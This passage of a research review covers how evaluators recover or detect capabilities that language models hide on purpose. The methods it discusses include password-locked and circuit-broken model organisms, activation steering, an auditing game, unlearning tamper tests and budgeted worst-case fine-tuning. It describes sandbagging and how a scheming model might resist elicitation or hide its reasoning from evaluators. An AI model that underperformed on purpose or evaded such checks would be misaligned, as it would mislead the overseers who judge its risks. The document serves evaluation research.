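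Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the model runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability, but steering did not. On programming tasks with the circuit-broken model, only fine-tuning worked. They concluded that evaluators should fine-tune wherever they can.

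Fine-tuning did much worse against a later attempt to build the same kind of lock. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, made their own circuit-broken models and tested them on school science questions. With the password, the models scored within 4 percentage points of the best possible result, so the ability was present, but fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance.

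In this study, fine-tuning clearly missed an ability that the weights contained. It was only a comparison method, though, so a longer run or other settings might have done better. The disagreement with Hofstätter and colleagues suggests that the outcome depends on exactly how researchers build the lock and fine-tune the model.

### Changing activations instead of weights

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in whether steering had failed because of how researchers had done it. At one layer of a model, the activations for a token form a long list of numbers, h. The team recorded these lists for about 40 questions with the password and without it. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, v, scaled to length 1. They then ran the locked model and replaced h with

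h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here h·v measures how far the activations lie along v, and t* is the average of h·v when the password is present. The formula replaces the current value of h·v with t*, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount regardless of the starting activations.

In one small Qwen model, the measurement was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As the researchers moved it from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for most of the first half, rose steeply around 61% of the way, and then levelled off. That puts the threshold near +31. Setting the value to zero leaves it well below the threshold, and on average recovered only about a third of the hidden performance. Adding too small a push would fail for the same reason.

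The team made this change at the five layers where a search found it had the greatest effect. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the change recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Adding random noise to the weights, which other researchers had proposed as a way to expose sandbagging, recovered at most 3%.

| Type of lock | Share recovered by changing activations |
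|---|---|
| Password, science questions (eleven models) | 94–101% |
| Locked by reinforcement learning (three models) | 95–101% |
| Password, programming (three models specialised in code) | 92–105% |
| Password, programming (one general model) | 39% |
| Password with circuit breaking, science questions | −11% |

The negative figure means the model did slightly worse than before. The team also tried the method on Hofstätter and colleagues' models. It recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two password-locked Mistral models, but only 44% in a Gemma model. The Mistral results show that steering can work on models where it had seemed to fail. On the circuit-broken model, steering appeared to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at which answer letter was most probable. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share fell to 35%.

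*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), a companion study, proposes an explanation for why the choice of layer matters. It suggests that the early layers record whether to answer badly, and a later layer uses that record to determine the answer. If so, a change at a single layer should recover the ability only between those two points. Such changes recovered it in 28 of 33 runs on locks made by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with a median recovery of 96%. They failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, where the lock alters the record and the answer together.

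### Why outsiders cannot use this method

Changing activations means stopping the computation partway through, reading thousands of numbers at a chosen layer, and replacing them. This requires a copy of the weights or a developer willing to run the procedure. A customer of a closed service has neither but can still upload demonstrations, so fine-tuning is the strongest of these methods that customers can use.

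Even with the weights, an evaluator would need examples of the model doing its best. Le and colleagues got these examples by using the password. In two models, as few as two pairs of examples, with and without the password, were enough to recover 97% of the hidden performance. The pairs didn't have to come from the task being tested, since a direction found on school science questions also recovered hidden performance on hazardous biology questions. But when the researchers didn't use the password at all, recovery on hazardous topics fell to about 28%. Matching fine-tuning therefore depended on the password, which fine-tuning did not use and which an evaluator might not have in a real case of sandbagging.

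A direction found for one kind of lock also worked poorly against another. The direction for models told in the prompt to answer badly recovered about 0% of the hidden ability in models locked by fine-tuning. An evaluator who did not know how an ability was hidden therefore could not rely on a direction taken from a laboratory model.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found a related signal in larger models, with 20 to 70 billion weights. When a prompt told the models to give wrong answers, groups of attention heads, the units that combine information from different positions in the text, became less coordinated. Switching off the most affected heads recovered more of the hidden performance, on average, than switching off the same number at random, and it lowered performance by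 at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. This method, too, requires access to the weights and a comparison with honest answers.

### A blind test with honest models mixed in

Recovering an ability is easier than proving that a model was hiding it, because fine-tuning can also improve an honest model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) measured both missed detections and false accusations in a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had made the models.

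The first team made the task difficult. Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, imitated a much smaller Llama on many kinds of test unless given a password. Oak, built from the same large model, did so only on hacking puzzles. Of the three honest models, two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The third, Yew, was the small Llama padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a bigger model.

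| Model | What it was | Verdict before training was allowed | Verdict after training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles only | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | False alarm | False alarm |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages | False alarm | Cleared |
| Yew | Honest, small model made to look large | False alarm | False alarm |

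In the first phase, the investigators could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations. They spent up to 160 person-hours and judged one of five models correctly. They were wrong about Cedar, which they confidently called the only model fit to deploy. Their one correct verdict, on Oak, was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of it on a set of reasoning tasks where it was not sandbagging.

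In the second phase, the investigators could fine-tune the models. For each test, they trained a model for many passes on one correct answer written by a Claude model, then checked whether its score jumped. Cedar's scores rose by roughly the amount that had been hidden, and the investigators changed their verdict on it. They ended with two correct verdicts out of five.

Some of the remaining errors came from a lack of time. The investigators never trained Yew, and they never trained Oak on the hacking puzzles. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on these puzzles after the contest, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. One demonstration of the right task thus unlocked both sandbagging models. But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so well over half of the gain from training went beyond what the lock had hidden. An evaluator who attributed all 35 points to sandbagging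 would have greatly overestimated it.

It was harder to avoid raising the scores of honest models. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on graduate-level science questions by 10 points, and the investigators still suspected it of sandbagging. The small Llama used as a trusted comparison also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. In noughts and crosses, most models went from lower scores to nearly perfect play after one demonstration, because the computer opponent always made the same replies and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. The demonstration had taught them how to win, and their scores rose more than in most cases of sandbagging. The investigators also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which tends to inflate the gains of honest and sandbagging models alike.

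Training on the wrong task could fail to reveal a hidden ability. Training Cedar on one science demonstration raised its score on hacking puzzles by 17 points. Training Oak on one reasoning demonstration raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training in one subject could unlock ability in others, but their models were hiding ability in all of those subjects. Oak answered as well as it could on everything except the hacking puzzles, so training it on other tasks did not discourage the behaviour that hid its hacking skill. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help with either sandbagger, although it had worked in some earlier experiments that used data closer to the tests.

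Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers should for now focus on removing possible sandbagging, by fine-tuning on the same kind of task as the test, rather than on detecting it. They studied ten models, including those from an easier practice round, and only one team of investigators, which is too small a sample to estimate how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

### Is a planted lock too easy to open?

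A researcher can create a password lock with a fairly short fine-tuning run, and Jain and colleagues had already shown that such training may leave an old ability almost unchanged. An ability hidden by a developer's much longer post-training, or by a model acting on its own goals, might be harder to recover. If so, the success of fine-tuning on locked models would make fine-tuning look more reliable than it is.

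Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this objection with their tiny models. Some models learned the functions first and the lock later, while others had the lock in their training data from the beginning. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small. This answers the worry that only a late, superficial lock can be opened, but a model with 18 million weights that applies functions to digits is much smaller and simpler than a commercial assistant.

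A locked model may also be unusually easy to unlock, because locking trains it on thousands of good answers to the same task that it will later do badly. A single demonstration may therefore be enough to recover the good behaviour. In a post about the study, Roger and Greenblatt accept that a model hiding an ability for its own reasons might need more demonstrations, since it may never have seen such examples. They also note that larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which would help the evaluator. On balance, they thought it likely that 100 ideal demonstrations would recover 95% of the hidden performance on a task as narrow as competition mathematics, even in a scheming model.

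Their reason is that supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answers more likely even if the model is trying to withhold them. Roger and Greenblatt were less confident that the effect would spread to other tasks. Unlike a password-locked model, a scheming model would have a reason to limit how its training generalises, and it might be able to give good answers on the training task while still withholding them on others. They also thought their reinforcement learning results could be considerably too optimistic for a model that was trying to hide its abilities.

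They consider the evidence weaker for abilities that a model fails to show for ordinary reasons, which could be easier or harder to recover than the experiments suggest. Nothing in such a model keeps the ability hidden, so training on a few subjects may unlock many others. But good answers may also be much less accessible than in a model recently trained to give them. Abilities left over from pretraining in a commercial assistant are of this kind, so the rapid recovery from one demonstration may not carry over to the case a customer is most likely to face.

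Researchers could answer the objection better with models whose hidden abilities were harder to unlock, but such models have proved difficult to make. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports difficulty in training sandbagging models that could withstand even weak countermeasures. Its experiments used models prompted to underperform, and training raised their scores largely by making them worse at following the prompt.

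Taylor and colleagues add that deliberately trained underperformance may, in one respect, be harder to detect than sandbagging a model plans itself. Their models had learned to underperform without working out when to do it. A model that had to plan its sandbagging might do so in its written reasoning, where an evaluator could read it, but customers of services that hide the reasoning could not.

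## How much a failed fine-tuning run should count

A failed fine-tuning run on a commercial model should lower an evaluator's confidence that the model has a latent ability. It should lower that confidence more if the run was likely to succeed when the ability was there.

### The arithmetic of a failed run

Suppose an evaluator decides in advance what score will count as success. The run's power, q, is the chance that it succeeds if the ability is latent. The run may also succeed when the ability is absent, because the training data can teach it. Call that chance f, and let p be the evaluator's probability, before the run, that the ability is latent. Bayes' rule then gives

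P(latent | failure) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

P(latent | success) = pq / [pq + (1 − p)f]

In an invented example, 100 of 200 models have the ability in latent form, so p is 50%. A weak run with a power of 40% succeeds on 40 of those 100 models and fails on 60. It also creates the ability in 5 of the other 100 and fails on 95. Of the 155 failures, 60 (39%) come from models that had the ability all along. A failed run therefore lowers the evaluator's estimate only from 50% to 39%.

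| Invented run | Power | Chance of teaching the ability | Probability of a latent ability after failure | After success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 5% | 39% | 89% |
| Weak, with data that could teach the task | 40% | 30% | 46% | 57% |
| Strong | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |

We learn little from the weak run in the first row unless it succeeds. With richer training data, even a successful run gives little evidence about where the ability came from. But if the strong run fails, that is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, so some failed runs are informative.

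An evaluator who doesn't know a run's power can't assume the higher figure. If the power is equally likely to be 40% or 95%, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to about 25%. Repeating a weak run helps only if the repeats can fail for different reasons. Five independent failures at 40% power would lower the probability from 50% to about 9%, but five runs on the same bad demonstrations provide little more evidence than one.

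The starting probability matters too. If a developer has shown that another model built on the same pretrained weights has the ability, an evaluator might reasonably start at 90%. If the strong run then failed, the probability that the model has the ability would still be about 32%.

### Eight ways to miss an ability

Most of the reasons a run can miss a latent ability have a direct test.

| Possible cause of failure | Test |
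|---|---|
| Poor demonstrations | Use demonstrations from a better source, or have the model reword them |
| Wrong prompt format | Train and test under several layouts |
| Too few examples | Train on larger and larger samples and see whether the score is still rising |
| Bad settings or an unlucky random seed | Try a range of learning rates and training lengths, and repeat runs with new seeds |
| Too small an adapter | Raise the rank, or compare with full fine-tuning on an open model |
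| No successful attempts for reinforcement learning to reward | Sample many answers before training and count the correct ones |
| Damage to other skills | Run general tests before and after training |
| A model that holds back | Try the procedure on a locked model, or change the activations if the weights are available |

If each of these eight causes has an independent 10% chance of spoiling a run, the run's power is only 0.9⁸, or 43%. To reach 95% power, an evaluator would have to reduce each chance to about 0.6%.

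Fine-tuning settings deserve particular care. For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and method. They note that outside testers often found safeguards much less durable than the safeguards' developers had reported. They also counted a result only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. An evaluator looking for a latent ability needs a similar check, because a run that damages a model's general skills can lower its score on the task it was meant to improve.

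A model that holds back is the hardest case to check, because more data and better settings may not help. Niyigaba and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as the most widely used way to recover sandbagged abilities, so a weakness in it would affect many evaluations. Adding a second method helps most if that method fails for different reasons. The activation method that Le and colleagues tested doesn't train on correct answers, so poor demonstrations could not affect it, though it worked best with the password.

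A customer of a closed service can run most of the tests in the table, except those that depend on settings the provider hides or on access to the weights.

### Fine-tuning as a stress test

Prompting alone can be very poor at revealing capabilities a model has. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 65 versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning, in this case training meant to remove knowledge of biology with possible harmful uses. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompting methods and six methods that changed the weights or activations.

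The table shows the original model and the best version from each of three unlearning methods. The biology test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The last column measures how well the model holds a conversation.

| Model | Biology score | After the best prompting method | After the best change to weights or activations | Conversation score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
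| Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

An evaluator who only prompted the rerouted model would have seen it score close to chance and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Changing the model brought back nearly all of it. The model in the last row still scored low after being changed, but it could barely hold a conversation, so its low score may reflect general damage rather than removal of the knowledge.

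Che and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is less likely than prompting to understate what a model can do. For each of 65 models, they took the better of two fine-tuning runs, one with LoRA and one on all the weights. This result matched or beat the best of five prompting methods on 64 of the models. It also did at least as well on 60 models as a prompting method from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen. The fine-tuning runs were short, with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

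Testing a model by fine-tuning it has been compared to structural engineering, in which a building has to withstand several times the load its designers expect. If a model still fails at a task after fine-tuning has changed its weights, a new prompt probably won't make it succeed either. That would make fine-tuning useful even to an evaluator who worries only about users who can't fine-tune.

The pattern is encouraging but not a guarantee. All 65 models came from one original, and 64 were checkpoints from just eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. The knowledge was also present before the researchers tried to remove it, and they had not put the models through months of other training that might have obscured it. In chess, fine-tuning a model on one layout can still bring out less of its ability than another layout does.

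### Controls for both kinds of error

An evaluator can estimate a run's power most directly with positive controls, by applying the same procedure to abilities known to be present and counting how often it finds them. A customer could choose an ability that the model shows with a carefully built prompt but not with a plain one, then check whether fine-tuning brings it out with the plain prompt.

A few successful controls don't show that a procedure has high power. If it succeeds on 20 controls out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a failed run would lower a 50% probability that the model has the capability to about 13%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row.

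The controls also have to resemble the suspected ability. Fine-tuning worked well on Le and colleagues' password-locked models but poorly on their circuit-broken ones, so using only password-locked models as controls would have been misleading.

Negative controls estimate f, the chance of teaching the ability, by applying the procedure to models known to lack it. Few evaluators have such models, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made their own for *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full text collection and others after removing documents related to the kind of biology Che and colleagues studied. The stricter of their two filters removed 8–9% of the documents. They also used circuit breaking to suppress the knowledge in models already trained on unfiltered text.

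The researchers therefore had models that had learned the material, models that had learned it and then had it suppressed, and models that had seen very little of it. They fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. They ran the experiment four times, twice with LoRA and twice with full fine-tuning. Each run needed only two GPUs and about 17 hours.

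O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing post-training methods. In a further control, fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology quickly brought back the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. Unrelated text can't teach biology, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge in their weights.

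Failure on the filtered models is strong evidence that they lack the knowledge, because the same kind of training succeeded on the suppressed models, where the knowledge was only hidden. Without that comparison, a reader could have blamed the failure on poor data or settings.

### Test formats and scaling curves

The format of a test can create false positives as well as false negatives. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. One method of changing activations raised scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the second, so they suspected that it had taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

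A scaling curve shows whether the evaluator stopped too soon. If a model scores 22% after 100 examples, 27% after 1,000 and 33% after 10,000, the scores have not levelled off, and more data might raise them further. If the scores are 22%, 23% and 22%, extra data of that kind is unlikely to help. The evaluator should draw a similar curve for compute by varying the number of training steps or sampled answers, because too few of either can look like a lack of ability.

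Rising and flat curves are both hard to interpret without controls. A rising curve may mean that the data are teaching the ability rather than revealing it, and measuring excess description length (EDL) could help to show whether they are. A flat curve may come before a sudden improvement. It is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if a positive control starts to improve after 50 examples and the suspected ability shows no change after 5,000.

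Even a careful negative result applies only to what the evaluator tested. The filtered models lacked stored knowledge, but they answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so connecting them to a search engine might have supplied what they lacked. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that other methods could probably have recovered more.

### A seven-figure budget for gpt-oss

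OpenAI used a stated budget to decide how far to test gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in 2025. Once people can download a model's weights, they can fine-tune it however they like, so testing only the released version was not enough. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled team with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The team could collect specialised data and train the model further, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

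OpenAI's researchers took the role of that team and trained the larger gpt-oss model in biology and cybersecurity, using the reinforcement learning system the company uses to train its own reasoning models. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields.

In biology, the scores rose substantially, partly because the tuned model no longer refused to answer. The released model had scored 0% on one written test because it always refused, so that score did not measure its knowledge. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the tuned model beat o3 on one by a single point and did worse on the others. On a set of outside tests, the two were about equal on average.

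In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. The tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues checked several explanations for the weak cybersecurity result. They tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, then had gpt-oss reword those solutions in case the style was hard to imitate. They also let the model choose among several next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. Many failures came from poor use of time and tools or giving up too early, not from a lack of security knowledge. The original model had never refused these tasks and had already been trained extensively to use tools, so there were fewer easy gains than in biology.

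The researchers estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching source code for flaws in private, but much less so for an intruder trying to avoid notice.

The study is a much stronger negative result than one failed run, because the researchers varied the method and stated what kind of attacker they had in mind. It still lacked a good positive control in cybersecurity. The improvement in biology shows that the training system worked, but much of that gain came from removing refusals, and the team did not test the procedure on a model with a hidden hacking skill. They had only 264 puzzles for training and used fairly simple tools, and they list both as reasons their result might be too low. They add that further pretraining might have brought out more capability.

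The evidence therefore suggests that a team with that budget and similar methods would probably not have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3, but it doesn't rule out further abilities in the weights.

The study also shows why an evaluator should be careful about expecting a model to lack a capability because its training data was filtered. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without the same cuts. O'Brien and colleagues filtered far more thoroughly and saw a much clearer effect.

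### What companies promise and what studies report

Most large developers have safety frameworks, policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans by 2024 to use fine-tuning when testing for dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning is a better starting point than prompting alone, but a promise to fine-tune doesn't set a minimum for data quality, run size or the chance of success.

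The frameworks' commitments are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, where a company that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks would have scored only 39%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. These scores measure what companies wrote down, and the companies' testing may be better or worse.

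The wording matters more now that frameworks have legal standing. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. It is hard to tell when a company has broken a commitment to "appropriate" testing, but a commitment to run named controls at a stated budget would be much easier to check.

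Published evaluations of language models also rarely report every setting that affects a model's performance. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this in an audit that first appeared in May 2026. Among the 3,052 papers with full text and a model whose settings they could identify, only 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied. About 72% described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools reported whether the model had access to them. Only 18.4% gave the date of the test, which matters because a company may change a model without changing its name.

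The share of papers that reported complete settings rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026. A reader who doesn't know whether a model had access to tools can't judge how likely the test was to find an ability. Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general and not just the models tested. The audit did not check how often studies report fine-tuning details such as learning rates, numbers of examples or failed trials.

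### Where to stop

An evaluator can always try another format, better demonstrations or a longer run, so no negative result can rule out every possibility. Evaluators still have to stop somewhere, and most decisions depend on what a particular kind of actor could achieve, not on the best result anyone could get.

Let P*(B) be the best success rate that elicitation could reach with a budget of B. If an evaluator uses procedure e and stays within that budget, then

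P(e) ≤ P*(B) ≤ P*

The evaluator's score is still only a lower bound, even on P*(B). Treating it as a rough ceiling assumes that the actor would not find a better procedure for the same money. That assumption is reasonable when the evaluator is a developer with full access to the weights, experienced staff and better data, and the actors are customers who have none of these. Spending ten times the assumed budget adds a margin, much like the extra load in Che and colleagues' building example. The assumption is weaker when the evaluator is an outside customer, who may have less skill and access than the people whose success the test is meant to predict.

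The budget should cover more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 training steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. Good data may be the main obstacle. The biology datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create, so a limit stated only in training steps would be a poor measure of the effort involved.

The number of people trying also matters. Suppose a particular format would reveal an ability, and each user has a 0.5% chance of trying it. A single user will almost certainly miss it, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent users finds it is over 99%. A test based on one small actor would therefore badly underestimate what a large group of such actors could discover.

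As methods improve, fine-tuning on the same budget can also reveal more. The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests and withdraw fine-tuning if the results change, but a developer can't recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. A negative result at a realistic budget may be enough for a decision about releasing either kind of model, yet the weights may hold an ability that would take a larger budget or a better method to find.
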